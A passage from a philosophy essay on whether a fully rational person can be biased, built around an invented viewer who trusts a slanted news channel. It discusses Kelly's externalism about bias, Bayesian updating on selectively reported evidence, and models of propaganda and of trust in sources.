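# Can rationality require bias? The case of the person who trusts slanted political sources

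## The question and the three claims that cannot all be true

In everyday speech, a biased person is someone whose opinions lean to one side when they shouldn't. A rational person, in the sense used here, believes as she should given the aim of getting things right. Philosophers call this epistemic rationality, as distinct from the rationality of actions. Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton University, thinks a person can be fully rational and biased at once, though it is natural to think otherwise. He holds that a person's social surroundings can make her biased even when nothing has gone wrong in her thinking, and that rationality sometimes requires bias. Politics is an obvious place to test the idea, since people learn most of what they know about it from others, some of whom slant what they pass on.

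### Dana and her channel

Dana, an invented example that is not Kelly's, gets her political news from a single television channel, which her parents watched and her neighbours still watch. Every report she has been able to check, whether on election counts, strike dates or a new bus timetable, has turned out right. The channel reports no falsehoods, but its editors favour one party and serve it by choosing which true stories to run. When cities cap rents, viewers hear about the city where landlords stopped doing repairs but not the one where tenants could afford to stay. The reviewer of Kelly's book for Public Discourse (2023) describes this kind of bias as selecting true facts that add up to a misleading narrative.

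Dana has no good reason to suspect any of this. She has no stake in which party is right. She would readily change her mind about rent caps if the channel's reports changed, and she never draws a conclusion stronger than the reports warrant. But each story shifts her views a little, mostly in the same direction, and after some years her opinions on rents, policing, wind farms and school funding all lean toward one party.

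That is a strong stipulation. Most real viewers have heard someone call their channel slanted, and that is part of their evidence. The case assumes that Dana has come across no such criticism that a sensible person would act on.

She defers to the channel's reports. To defer is to believe something because a trusted source says it, as when a patient takes two tablets a day because the pharmacist told her to, without having her own opinion about the pharmacology. Everyone needs to defer to others in everyday life.

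### The three claims

Here are three things one might say about Dana:

1. Dana responds impeccably to her total evidence, and so is fully rational.
2. Dana is biased.
3. No fully rational person is biased.

They cannot all be true. If Dana is fully rational, and no fully rational person is biased, then Dana is not biased. Yet there are good reasons to accept each claim.

Whether she is rational depends on her total evidence, which is everything she has to go on at a time, including what she knows about her sources. The philosopher Alex Worsnip shows why that knowledge matters in *The Obligation to Diversify One's Sources*, with an example adapted from Roger White. You arrive at a party full of economics professors and ask several of them whether interest rates will go up this year. They all say yes, which is ordinarily decent evidence. Then you discover that someone asked every professor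 the same question at the door, then led away and shot those who did not say yes. This discovery changes your total evidence even though the answers you heard are the same, and you should now discount them, perhaps entirely.

Suppose instead that the shootings happened but you have no way of knowing. Worsnip says you then need not discount anything, because the requirement applies only if you know about the filter. Dana is like the guest who never finds out, and her editors are like the gunman at the door.

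This verdict rests on evidentialism, the view that a person's evidence settles what it is rational for her to believe. A man whose dog has been missing for a year might sleep better if he believed the dog was alive, but on the evidentialist view only his evidence matters, and his evidence is a year without a sighting. It would also make no difference if the dog were alive in the next county without his knowing, because he doesn't have that fact, just as Dana doesn't have the facts about her editors. Endre Begby makes a parallel point in *Prejudiced Belief*, on a Cardiff University blog. Families and school curricula spread prejudiced beliefs, he says, but what people hear from them is still evidence, and potentially very strong evidence.

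Worsnip himself separates how people gather evidence from how they form beliefs on it, and he thinks that someone who filters her own evidence without realising it is open to criticism even if she then reasons well. So it matters that Dana did not pick her channel to hear agreeable news. It also matters that the first claim rests on an inference from how she responds to her evidence to whether she is fully rational, which a critic may want to resist.

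Dana also seems to be biased. Anyone who knew the channel could predict her opinion on a question she had not yet thought about by asking which answer suits the party. Nobody who knew this would choose her as a neutral moderator for a debate on rent caps. The history of the word fits her as well. In a passage that Princeton Alumni Weekly reprinted, Kelly traces "bias" to lawn bowls, whose players used balls with extra weight on one side, usually lead. This bias made the balls roll in a curve. Dana's opinions are likewise pulled to one side, although the source of the pull seems to be the channel. On Kelly's (2022) general account in *Bias*, bias typically involves a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. If accuracy is such a norm, Dana departs from it systematically, since her mistakes fall on one side.

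The claim that no fully rational person is biased is appealing because calling someone biased is a criticism. If you went over every step of Dana's reasoning and found no fault, it is hard to see what you would be criticising. Philosophers have made a similar assumption about prejudice. According to a 2022 review of Begby's *Prejudice* in the Philosophical Quarterly, Begby finds that they have tended to treat prejudiced beliefs as always "a symptom of some kind of breakdown of epistemic rationality", an assumption he rejects.

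There are two cheap ways out of the conflict, and neither works. One is to say that "biased" has a harmless meaning. Antony (2022) argues that a bias is fundamentally just a bent or tendency, and that biases in this neutral sense are crucial to our coming to know the world at all. If Dana were biased only in that sense, her rationality would be under no threat. But the second and third claims both use the word in its pejorative sense, the one in which calling a person biased is a criticism, as it isn't when a gambler calls a coin biased. (Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a separate non-pejorative sense in the first place, which would close this exit altogether.)

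The other easy way out is to point to cases where someone has excellent reasons to act in a biased way. The Public Discourse reviewer imagines a terrorist leader who orders a basketball referee to fix a final and threatens to murder his family if he refuses. If the referee obeys, he is biased in the pejorative sense, yet reason and morality both demand that he obey. This shows that a biased action can be reasonable, but it doesn't affect the claim about epistemic rationality, because the referee may know perfectly well who fouled whom. In Dana's case, the bias is in her beliefs, and nobody is threatening her.

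At least one of the three claims must therefore be given up. A follower of Kelly accepts that Dana is both rational and biased, and rejects the claim that rational people are never biased. He must then accept a criticism of Dana that isn't a criticism of anything she did with her evidence. The reviewer of *Bias* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews would instead deny that she is biased. He holds that basing your beliefs on the evidence involves no bias even when the evidence is misleading, so on his view Dana is only misinformed. He then has to explain why her opinions are so easy to predict. One can also insist that she is biased and conclude that she is not fully rational, perhaps because rationality covers how people choose their sources, or perhaps because it depends on more than the evidence they have. On that view, Dana seems to fall short because she lacks information that she had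 no reason to look for.

### Compatible with bias, or requiring it

One example of a fully rational person who is biased is enough to refute the claim that no fully rational person is biased. Kelly goes further in the abstract of his talk *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, where he writes that in some cases "the only way to escape being biased is to be irrational".

Rationality requires a person to be biased only if every response that is rational for her would leave her biased. Suppose her evidence makes it rational either to believe something or to suspend judgment. If believing would make her biased and suspending judgment would not, then rationality is compatible with bias in her case but does not require it.

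Dana seems to fit the stronger claim, because to hold a balanced view of rent caps she would have to ignore reports she has every reason to trust. But this concerns only what she should believe tonight, on the evidence she has, and she could still watch a different channel tomorrow.

Kelly has been working toward this position for some years. In his 2022 book, he claimed that rationality and morality sometimes require us to be biased. His list of 2024 talks on the subject includes ones at the University of Barcelona in June and Washington University in St. Louis in October. In the Barcelona announcement, he promised new arguments for the ideas he had first suggested in the book, while granting that many people find his claims "deeply counterintuitive if not obviously false". In December 2025, he posted *Political Epistemology, Rationality, and Externalism about Bias*, a paper forthcoming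 in the journal Philosophical Issues.

### What it is that is biased

Everyone in this dispute can agree that Dana's channel is biased. It is less clear what this implies about Dana, because bias does not automatically pass from a source to the evidence it supplies, from that evidence to a belief, or from a belief to the believer.

In the Princeton Alumni Weekly passage, Kelly observes that complaints about media bias are mainly about institutions, not individuals. People disagree about what makes an outlet biased. Worsnip prefers to ask why an outlet's journalists report what they do, and he counts reporting as biased when illicit, non-epistemic influences have shaped it. Dana's channel is biased by this standard, since its editors pick stories to help a party. Worsnip objects to defining an unbiased outlet as an even-handed one, because "balanced" coverage of a question on which the evidence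 is clear leaves a false impression of doubt. He also objects to defining it as an accurate one, because anyone who disagrees with you will then look biased to you.

A body of evidence is biased when it gives an unrepresentative picture of the facts, regardless of how someone collected it. The Public Discourse reviewer describes a presidential pollster who interviews a thousand people in one small Californian city. The method is bad, but the sample is representative because the city happens to mirror the whole country. Likewise, a viewer who watched two channels with opposite slants might end up with a fair sample of stories, but Dana does not.

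A person can hold a biased belief without being a biased person. A traveller who watches Dana's channel for one evening in a hotel may go home with a skewed idea of what rent caps do. One might call that belief biased, but it would be odd to call her biased because of it. On Kelly's account, people's biases are dispositions to depart from a norm, and Dana, who has trusted the channel for years, looks much more like someone with such a disposition.

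Kelly also denies that any one kind of biased thing is more fundamental than all the others. Kishore (2024), reviewing *Bias*, takes him to hold that a person's bias derives from other things related to her, such as a biased belief. This view would allow something outside Dana to make her biased. But an opponent can grant that the channel, the evidence and even her beliefs are biased, and still deny that she is.

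### Two kinds of externalism

In the 2025 paper Kelly defends the thesis that a person's biases do not supervene on her internal states and how those states cause one another. One thing supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. The average mark in an exam supervenes on the individual marks, because the average cannot change unless somebody's mark does. Whether a script is the best in its class does not supervene on what is written in it, because two students in different classes could write identical answers with only one of them coming top.

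Philosophers use "externalism" for the view that some property, like coming top, depends partly on things outside whatever has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Externalism About Mental Content* gives a mosquito bite as a trivial example. A surgeon could make a mark on the skin that nobody could tell from a bite, but it would not be a bite, because no mosquito made it. The best-known use of the idea concerns the content of thoughts. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that a different substance fills its rivers, and argued that two people alike inside, one on each planet, could mean different things by "water". Kelly's thesis has the same form but does not depend on Putnam being right.

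We can apply the thesis to bias by imagining a duplicate of Dana with the same internal states: the same memories of the same broadcasts, the same trust, and the same opinions. But the duplicate's channel is not slanted. In her country, rent caps did mostly end in unrepaired buildings, and the editors who ran those stories were showing viewers what was typical. According to internalism about bias, the two women are alike in their biases, so either both are biased or neither is. Externalism about bias allows that Dana is biased and her duplicate is not.

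Externalism about bias is different from the truism that slanted media make people biased, which an internalist can accept. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, radiation causes cancer, yet having cancer is an internal state of the body. Similarly, a slanted channel might cause a bias that is internal to the viewer. Much psychological research treats bias as internal in this way. Loaiza (2025), in *Sesgo implícito, externalismo y segunda persona*, argues that experiments built on the Implicit Association Test presuppose this view, because they identify having an implicit bias with having a certain association between concepts. Kelly claims that two people could match in every such association and still differ in their biases.

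Externalism about justification is the separate thesis that whether a belief is justified depends partly on facts outside the believer's perspective. In *Radical Externalism*, Srinivasan defines the internalism she opposes as the view that justification supervenes on facts to which the believer has introspective access. This base is narrower than the one in Kelly's thesis because it excludes internal states that a person cannot detect in herself, such as some associations.

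A philosopher can accept externalism about bias without accepting externalism about justification, or the reverse. If externalism is right about bias but internalism is right about justification, Dana and her duplicate are equally justified in their beliefs, though only Dana is biased. She is most clearly both rational and biased on this combination of views. If externalism is right about justification too, Dana's beliefs may be less justified than her duplicate's only because of what her editors leave out. It is then doubtful that she is fully rational, if rational beliefs have to be justified.

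## How faultless reasoning on slanted reports gives slanted beliefs

Dana ends up with lopsided opinions even though every report she hears is true and she never concludes more than the reports warrant. Basic probability explains how this happens and why her reasoning is faultless only under fairly demanding conditions.

### Five favourable studies

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds. You multiply the odds you gave a claim beforehand by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. The result is the odds you should give the claim now.

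Suppose Dana starts out thinking it 50% likely that rent caps usually lead landlords to stop doing repairs, which is odds of 1 to 1. Housing research is messy, so a study favours this claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. Each favourable study therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Dana's channel reports five studies, all favourable, and she takes them as a fair sample of the research. She multiplies her odds by 1.5 five times, which gives about 7.6 to 1, or a probability of about 88%.

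She could easily have reached 88% confidence even if the claim were false. Two studies in five would still favour it, so an editor with fifty studies could expect about twenty favourable ones, and he needs only five. A listener who was certain that he picked studies this way would stay at 50%, because she would expect to hear of five favourable studies whether or not the claim was true.

Now consider a wary listener, who also starts at 50% on rent caps but thinks there is a 10% chance that the channel airs only favourable studies. She has four possibilities to weigh:

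| Possibility | Probability beforehand | Chance of five favourable reports | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true, channel fair | 0.45 | 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078 | 0.0350 |
| Claim false, channel fair | 0.45 | 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.010 | 0.0046 |
| Claim true, channel filters | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0500 |
| Claim false, channel filters | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0500 |

The products add up to about 0.14. The rows in which the claim is true contribute 0.085, so she should think the claim only about 61% likely. The rows in which the channel filters contribute 0.1, so she should now think filtering about 72% likely. Her suspicion has grown because a filtering channel would always produce five favourable reports in a row, while a fair channel would do so only about one time in thirteen, even if the claim were true.

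### What selective reporting can do

People who think about evidence in this way have long worried about speakers who mislead without lying. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, a paid salesman, the "clever arguer", wants you to buy a closed box and believe it contains a diamond. The law forbids him to say anything false, but he can leave out whatever doesn't help the sale.

*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, works through a similar case with numbers. A coin lands on one side two times in three, and you have no idea which side. Someone flips it ten times and tells you, truthfully, that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If she had decided beforehand to report those three flips however they landed, you should be about 89% sure that the coin favours heads. But if her rule is to report every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have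 been tails, and you should be about 6% sure.

So a listener who knows the reporter's rule can learn something from what the reporter leaves out. Dana couldn't do this even if she knew about her editors, because she doesn't know how many studies they had to choose from.

The same essay explains why comparing sources may not help. If one reporter slants her reports, you can catch her because they differ from everyone else's. Slant is harder to detect when a whole community keeps quiet about the same facts because people face social penalties for mentioning them, even if each person is trying to be honest. Dana's neighbours watch the same channel she does, so their agreement with her is much weaker evidence than it seems.

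Selective reporting can also mislead people who have some access to the full evidence. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) modelled a strategy of the American tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that played up research favourable to smoking. In their simulation, scientists compare an established practice that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better. They run trials, share the results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The policy makers run no trials and start out doubtful about the new practice. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees all the scientists' results and passes on only those that make the new practice look worse.

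The propagandist doesn't invent anything or interfere with the research. Yet under many of the settings Weatherall and colleagues tried, the scientists converged on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. Without the propagandist, the policy makers lagged only slightly behind the scientists. When he was present, they did better if they listened to more scientists, but Dana doesn't have that protection.

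These policy makers resemble Dana more than the wary listener. They treat what the propagandist sends them as ordinary evidence, and they sometimes count one result twice, once when a scientist reports it and again when the propagandist forwards it. The simulation is good evidence of how far true reports can mislead people who suspect nothing, but it leaves open whether it is reasonable for them to suspect nothing. Weatherall and colleagues also found that journalists who are trying to be fair can have a similar effect without meaning to.

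### Whether Dana should have suspected something

So Dana's 88% confidence is faultless only if her evidence gives her very little reason to suspect that the channel filters its stories. Her checks on the channel's facts are good evidence that it doesn't lie, but hardly any evidence about how its editors choose what to run, because a channel that ran a slanted selection of true stories would pass those checks as easily as a fair one.

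A long enough run of one-sided reports would also reveal the filtering. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is only a 1% chance that the channel airs nothing but favourable studies. After ten favourable reports, her confidence in rent caps should be about 61%, and she should think filtering about 77% likely. If Dana had heard only stories that suited one party for years, she could hardly be reasoning faultlessly and still trust the channel to give her a fair sample, unless she had started with almost no doubt about it.

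But a slant can be much harder to detect than that. Suppose an editor airs fifteen favourable studies and ten unfavourable ones. If the claim is true, each study has a 0.6 probability of favouring it, so a fair channel would air this mixture on average. A trusting listener lets the ten unfavourable studies cancel ten of the favourable ones, and the remaining five bring him to 88% again. A wary listener starts with a 10% suspicion that the channel aims for a mixture like this whether or not the claim is true. She ends up at about 82% on the claim, and her suspicion rises only to about 16%. Including some unfavourable studies has made the editor far more persuasive to her.

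The case works only if Dana's channel is more like this one. Most of its stories push her in one direction, but some don't, and the mix wouldn't look strange to someone who thought the favoured conclusions were true.

Dana's opinions on separate questions lean toward the same party, which should surprise someone who expected each party to be right about half the time. Her channel may be filtering the news, or one party may be right more often. The second explanation is plausible, and her evidence on each question supports it, but she can't ignore the first. This pattern is probably the hardest thing to reconcile with the claim that Dana is faultless. Defenders of that claim have to say that nothing she knows makes a filter much more likely for her channel than for any other news source.

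### Judging a source by what you already believe

Dana might discover the slant if she tried another channel, but that depends on how much she trusts the new channel. People judge an unfamiliar source partly by whether it agrees with what they already think. This is often sensible, as when someone trusts a new atlas less because it puts Lisbon in Spain.

Suppose that Dana, who is now 88% confident in the claim about rent caps, comes across a commentator she knows nothing about. She thinks he is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a bluffer, who is right half the time. If he agrees with her about rent caps, her confidence that he is an expert should rise from 50% to about 62% by Bayes' rule. If he disagrees, it should fall to about 28%. His disagreement should also lower her confidence in the claim itself from 88% to about 76%, but she now has less reason to listen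 to him on the next question. A listener who had heard the opposite selection of studies, and was only 12% confident in the claim, would trust the same commentator less if he agreed with Dana and more if he disagreed with her.

*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2025) models the long-term effects of this kind of learning. Each person in the model follows one political issue after another, such as how well masks stop disease or how much fraud there was in an election, and never finds out the truth about any of them. She hears reports from sources whose accuracy she doesn't know. She also has her own reasoning, which includes anything she has seen for herself, such as at a polling station. This reasoning is a poor guide to the truth, and she may well know that, but she is certain, perhaps wrongly, that it doesn't lean toward either party.

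The person trusts a source more the better its reports match what she worked out for herself. Her own reasoning is so noisy that even a perfect source would match it only a little better than chance, so she treats a weak match as a sign of high accuracy. If she and the source lean the same way politically, that will also make them match a little better, and she will mistake the match for accuracy.

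In the simplest version of the model, the trust she ends up with is:

trust = source's accuracy + (her bias × source's bias) ÷ accuracy of her reasoning

Accuracy here is correlation with the truth, and bias is correlation with a party's position after accounting for the truth. Suppose a person's reasoning has an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1. She will correctly trust a neutral outlet with an accuracy of 0.6 at 0.6. If a partisan outlet on her side has an accuracy of 0.3 and a bias of 0.7, she will trust it at 0.3 + (0.1 × 0.7) ÷ 0.2 = 0.65. She therefore prefers the partisan outlet, although it is half as accurate. Someone with the same bias in the other direction would estimate the partisan outlet's accuracy at slightly below zero.

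Several of the model's other results resemble familiar patterns in politics. If people know each party's position, those with a bias come to believe that their own side tends to be right, even though neither side is closer to the truth on average. They also think neutral sources are biased against them. If they are unsure how good their own reasoning is, they may come to overrate it.

Following several news outlets doesn't reliably correct slanted beliefs either. A reader can weight the outlets so that the blend matches her own leaning, and Gentzkow and colleagues show that disagreement may then be smaller than, the same as, or greater than it was when everyone followed one outlet.

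The people in this model apply Bayes' rule correctly, but most of them start with a small bias in their reasoning and are mistakenly certain that they have none. Those who start without the bias learn how accurate each source is, and they get close to the truth if good sources are available. So the model doesn't include a fully rational person who is biased. Someone who thinks that bias always begins with a fault in the believer can accept all of the model's results, and add that good reasoning may turn a small fault into a large error.

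Gentzkow and colleagues allow that the yardstick might be something other than a person's own reasoning, such as what her mother says or a news source she trusts greatly from the beginning. This reading is closer to Dana's case. If her yardstick is the channel she grew up with, the slant in her beliefs comes from the channel's editors, and we can criticise only her certainty that the channel is neutral. But the main results still hold when people allow for a small bias in their yardstick, and people with no trusted yardstick could never work out which sources to believe. Dana, like everyone else, may have to place some trust in a yardstick she hasn't tested.

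### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

In Dana's case other people select the evidence, but people can also skew their own evidence without misjudging any of it. Kelly described how in a 2008 paper, *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*. He starts from a 1979 experiment in which the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixture of studies on whether it deters murder. Each group became more confident of its original view, rather than moving closer to the other.

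According to the research Kelly draws on, people examined the studies they didn't like more closely, rather than ignoring them, and many of the flaws they found were real. They also looked harder for other ways to explain unwelcome results. Suppose that one of two neighbouring states has the death penalty and fewer murders. Someone who believes in deterrence will take this as a sign that the death penalty works and move on. A sceptic will look for another explanation and may think of a good one, such as that the state has an older population.

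Kelly argues that the sceptic should then be less impressed by the murder figures than the believer is, because how strongly data support a hypothesis depends on which rival explanations a person is aware of. He gives the example of Darwin, whose theory weakened the case for a divine designer just by offering another explanation of why animals are well suited to their surroundings.

He therefore distinguishes evidence in a narrow sense, meaning data such as crime figures, from evidence in a broad sense, which includes everything a person is aware of that bears on what she should believe. The two readers have the same data, but the sceptic knows of an explanation that the believer has never considered. Their evidence in the broad sense is therefore different, and each may be responding correctly to the evidence they have.

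Unlike the careful sceptic, a dogmatist who believes in deterrence reasons that any evidence against it must be misleading, and dismisses it unread. If he consults two equally reliable experts who disagree, he will agree with whichever one he consulted first. Kelly thinks this is plainly unreasonable, because the order in which you get your evidence shouldn't affect what you ought to believe once you have all of it. Order also affects the careful sceptic's beliefs, but only because her early opinions influence which explanations she later discovers.

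Kelly points out that scientists spend far more effort examining results that conflict with an accepted theory than results that fit it, and that nobody thinks worse of them for it. This casts doubt on the idea that people ought to examine all evidence equally hard. He grants that unequal scrutiny may be justified for a well-tested theory but not for an ordinary person's opinions. But he also thinks that how long to spend on a study is a practical question, which might depend on whether you have a plane to catch, and that it is separate from the question of what to believe given what you have found.

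He gives one example that is very close to Dana's. Your only source of information about a man called Leopold tells you everything bad about him and leaves out everything good, and you have no reason to distrust this source. Kelly says it isn't unreasonable for you to think badly of Leopold. It would be unreasonable to go on thinking so once you learned what your source had been doing. The same goes for people who learn about their own habit of scrutinising unwelcome evidence harder: they should become less confident of the opinions that have probably benefited from it. (Some philosophers take cases like these as a reason to reject evidentialism instead.)

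Kelly admits that his intuitions are less firm about the death penalty readers than about Leopold. The readers don't know that their evidence is skewed, but their own habits helped to skew it, whereas you had no part in what your source left out about Leopold. Dana had no part in what her sources left out either, so she is the better test of whether someone can be reasonable on slanted evidence. In the Leopold case, Kelly calls the sample of evidence biased, but he doesn't say that the person who relies on it is biased too.

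In *Bias*, fourteen years later, he speculates that "the rich get richer" over time. People with accurate, unbiased views on a subject will tend to judge well which sources to trust on it and so learn more from them, while people with biased views will tend to trust the wrong sources and be led further astray. The model by Gentzkow and colleagues gives this some support, but in the model the damage is limited because trust in each source eventually settles at a fixed level. Dana also can't tell which group she is in. If she watched a fair channel for a week, its reports on rent caps would conflict with much of what she has good reason to believe, and she could reasonably conclude that it was the slanted one.

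## The view that bias depends partly on a person's surroundings

Dana's opinions lean to one side because of the editors of the sources she trusts, not because of how she reasons. Her duplicate reasons in exactly the same way but trusts sources with different editors. Kelly thinks that this kind of difference, outside two people's heads, can make one of them biased and the other not. His view is easiest to understand by starting with the general account of bias in his 2022 book.

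### Missing in a pattern

Kelly introduces the account with three archers. One regularly hits the target. Another is unskilled and misses in random directions. The third has a hitch in his form that makes him miss low and to the left. Kelly compares a biased person to the third archer, who is disposed to miss that way even when he isn't shooting.

The archers illustrate Kelly's norm-theoretic account, the view that bias typically involves a systematic departure from a genuine norm. Departures are systematic if they aren't random, even if nobody planned them. A norm is genuine if people should follow it and have good reason to. A family with eight children is unusual, and a couple who share the housework equally may defy their neighbours' expectations, but neither has departed from a genuine norm, so these facts don't make them biased.

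The relevant norm varies from case to case. Statisticians call a method of estimation biased when its estimates tend to be too high or too low, so their norm is accuracy. Someone who keeps his old electricity supplier whenever a better deal comes along departs from a norm of practical rationality. A man who is rude to everyone breaks a moral norm without being biased (Kelly calls him an "unbiased jerk"), whereas a man who is rude mainly to women breaks it in a biased way. Because there are so many norms, a person may be unable to satisfy all of them at once, and this is how Kelly allows for the possibility that rationality can require bias.

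Kelly doesn't offer the account as a strict definition. A pupil who makes the same mistake in every long division departs systematically from a standard of correctness, yet nobody would ordinarily call her biased. Kelly discusses this example himself, and the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses it against him. Kelly replies that he wants to capture the theoretically interesting notion close to the everyday word, even if that means departing from ordinary usage in marginal cases. So showing that Dana is biased requires showing both that her errors have a pattern and that her case is more like the standard cases of bias than like the pupil's.

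Dana does seem to depart from a norm in a biased way. Kelly thinks that such departures often involve treating like cases differently, as when a referee calls fouls on one team that he ignores in the other. If two parties propose equally good housing policies, Dana will probably think better of one than of the other, whereas the pupil's mistake favours nobody.

### Many ways to have the same bias

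According to Kelly, people's biases are dispositions that can be realised in many ways. Fragility is similar, since a wine glass and a biscuit are both fragile though they are made of different materials. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024) describes three evaluators who reject Mary's application to study mathematics. Mr. T has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thinking. Ms. O believes in equality, but Mary just seems less suitable to her. MatGPT is a computer program trained on records of which past students went on to successful careers. All three are biased against Mary because she is a woman, but they have very little else in common.

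The point that a bias can be realised in many ways is easy to confuse with externalism about bias. It implies that two people who differ internally can share a bias, whereas externalism requires that two people who are internally identical can differ in their biases. An internalist can accept that Mr. T and Ms. O have the same bias, provided that anyone internally identical to Ms. O would also have it.

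Kelly comes closer to externalism when he denies that any one kind of biased thing is always the basic one. If a judge reaches a biased verdict by reasoning in a biased way, he might be biased because of his reasoning, or his reasoning might be biased because of the verdicts it leads to. Kelly thinks that which is more basic varies from case to case. He also argues that a news organisation could be biased even if it covered every event it reports without bias. Dana's channel could be an example, since the problem is which events its editors choose to cover. If the channel's bias doesn't have to come from biased reports, perhaps Dana's bias doesn't have to come from biased thinking.

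In a 2022 chapter, Kelly and Sarah McGrath appear to give one kind of bias more weight. According to Ballantyne and Dunning's (2022) summary in *Reason, Bias, and Inquiry*, Kelly and McGrath argue that facts about bias typically rest on facts about biased processes, with outcomes coming second. This could be a problem for anyone who wants to call Dana biased, because her thinking is a process and there is nothing wrong with it. But her thinking is only the last part of the process that produced her opinion on rent caps. The process began when an editor dropped the story about tenants who could afford to stay. If we count the whole process, it is biased, and much of it happens outside her. An internalist will reply that what happens in the newsroom is the editor's doing, not Dana's.

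### The argument from Dana's duplicate

As Kelly formulates it, externalism about bias is only the view that a person's biases do not supervene on her internal states and the causal relations among them. It is therefore true if there could be even one pair of people who are alike in all these respects but differ in their biases.

Kelly's book describes a woman who is convinced before a trial that the defendant is guilty, because she clearly saw him commit the crime. She would not qualify as an unbiased juror, but she is a perfectly good unbiased witness. Kelly concludes that the same person, with the same mental states, can be biased in one social role and unbiased in another.

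An internalist has a fairly easy answer to this. The woman has a single set of attitudes that would make anyone a biased juror but not a biased witness, and the same is true of any duplicate of her. Similarly, a man of average height may be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player without changing size. Dana and her duplicate are a harder case because they have the same role, as ordinary voters who follow the news.

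The following argument is a reconstruction from Kelly's book and summaries of his talks, and his own version may differ. Suppose first that Dana's editors slant their coverage in a way she could reasonably miss. On every question, they air fifteen studies favouring the party's side and ten against it, whatever the truth is. As before, Dana ends up 88% confident in the party's side each time. If the party is right on half the questions, she leans the wrong way on the other half, always in the party's favour.

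We can measure her bias as a statistician would, by averaging her errors with their direction included. When the party is right, her confidence is 0.88 and should ideally have been 1, so her error is −0.12. When the party is wrong, it should have been 0, so her error is +0.88. Her average error is:

0.5 × (−0.12) + 0.5 × 0.88 = +0.38

A viewer who follows the same rule of reasoning as Dana, but whose channel airs 25 studies picked at random, will lean the wrong way on about 15% of questions, because even a fair sample can mislead. But her errors are equally likely to fall on either side, and her average error is zero. Dana is like the archer with the hitch, while this viewer is like a good archer who sometimes misses. The difference between them comes entirely from what their channels air.

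Dana's duplicate has a fair channel, but she happens to have heard exactly what Dana has heard, because the party was mostly right on the questions that came up in her country. The two women differ in what they would have heard if the facts had been different. If rent caps had worked well, the duplicate's editors would have run different stories and she would have formed a different opinion, but Dana's editors would have run the same stories. So the best predictor of Dana's opinion on a new question is which answer suits the party, and the best predictor of her duplicate's is which answer is true.

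The argument then has four steps:

1. Someone who is disposed to get political questions wrong in one party's favour is biased toward that party.
2. Dana has this disposition, and her duplicate does not.
3. Dana and her duplicate have the same internal states, related to each other in the same way.
4. So a person's biases do not supervene on her internal states and the causal relations among them.

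The third step is true by stipulation, so an internalist has to reject one of the first two. They might deny that being inaccurate is enough to violate a genuine norm, as the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews does, or say that the disposition belongs to the channel rather than to Dana.

### Whether slant or falsehood makes the difference

Dana differs from her duplicate in two ways. Her editors slant the news, and the picture they give her is false. To find out which difference matters, we also need to consider a listener whose editors slant the news but give a true picture, and one whose editors don't slant it but give a false picture. The table lists all four listeners, who are exactly alike inside, with the verdicts that follow if the argument above is right.

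| Editors | Picture the listener gets | Her errors | Is she biased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted | False | Many, all on one side | Yes (Dana) |
| Slanted | True by luck | None so far, but she would believe the same if the facts were different | Yes, though it doesn't show |
| Honest | False by chance | Some now, but later ones could fall on either side | No, only misinformed |
| Honest | True | Few, on no particular side | No (Dana's duplicate) |

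It makes little difference whether the slanted editors also make things up. A single lie about a bus strike would deceive Dana about the strike but hardly make her biased, while weekly lies in the party's favour would leave her in much the same position as she is now.

Kelly allows that a severely biased person can be highly reliable if her bias fits her environment in the right way. The listener whose editors are slanted but whose opinions are true can therefore still be called biased, though that may seem harsh, since she reasons well and is right about everything. She resembles the pollster in the Public Discourse review, whose one Californian city happened to mirror the country. Similarly, the archer with the hitch would still have it if someone moved the target down and to the left, even though he would then hit the target every time.

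The listener who holds false opinions despite having honest editors has had bad luck. Her evidence is unrepresentative, and one might even call it biased, but she has no lasting tendency to err in any one direction. If she keeps listening, her mistakes should eventually even out.

So the slant is what biases Dana's opinions, and the falsehood only makes the slant visible. But a source can be slanted in this sense without anyone intending it. Suppose that Dana's editors are fair-minded, but they show crumbling stairwells more often than tenants who stay in their flats, because the stairwells make better television. Her opinions would then lean against rent caps year after year, just as they do when editors are working for a party. In the simulation by Weatherall and colleagues, fair-minded journalists could have much the same effect as a propagandist.

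If Dana's partisan editors make her biased, it is hard to see why the fair-minded ones wouldn't. This seems right, but it leaves externalists open to the objection that any lasting source of misleading evidence would then seem to make people biased, including the evidence that once led everyone to think the sun went around the earth.

### Whether the disposition is really Dana's

A glass is fragile because of how its parts hold together, and it stays fragile wherever you put it. If all dispositions were like this, Dana and her duplicate would have the same dispositions, and the second step of the argument would be false. Kelly's own comparisons are a little awkward for him here, because the archer's hitch is in his shooting form and the lead that gives a lawn bowl its bias is in the bowl. A perfectly balanced bowl also rolls in a curve if the green slopes, but no bowler would call that bowl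 biased. Dana could likewise be unbiased, with the slant in her beliefs coming from her surroundings.

The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick has argued that some dispositions, unlike fragility, are extrinsic, meaning that perfect duplicates can differ in them. Her examples include weight, vulnerability and a key's power to open a certain door. A key loses that power when a locksmith changes the lock, even though the key itself stays the same. A town may become vulnerable to flooding because someone upstream has removed a dam.

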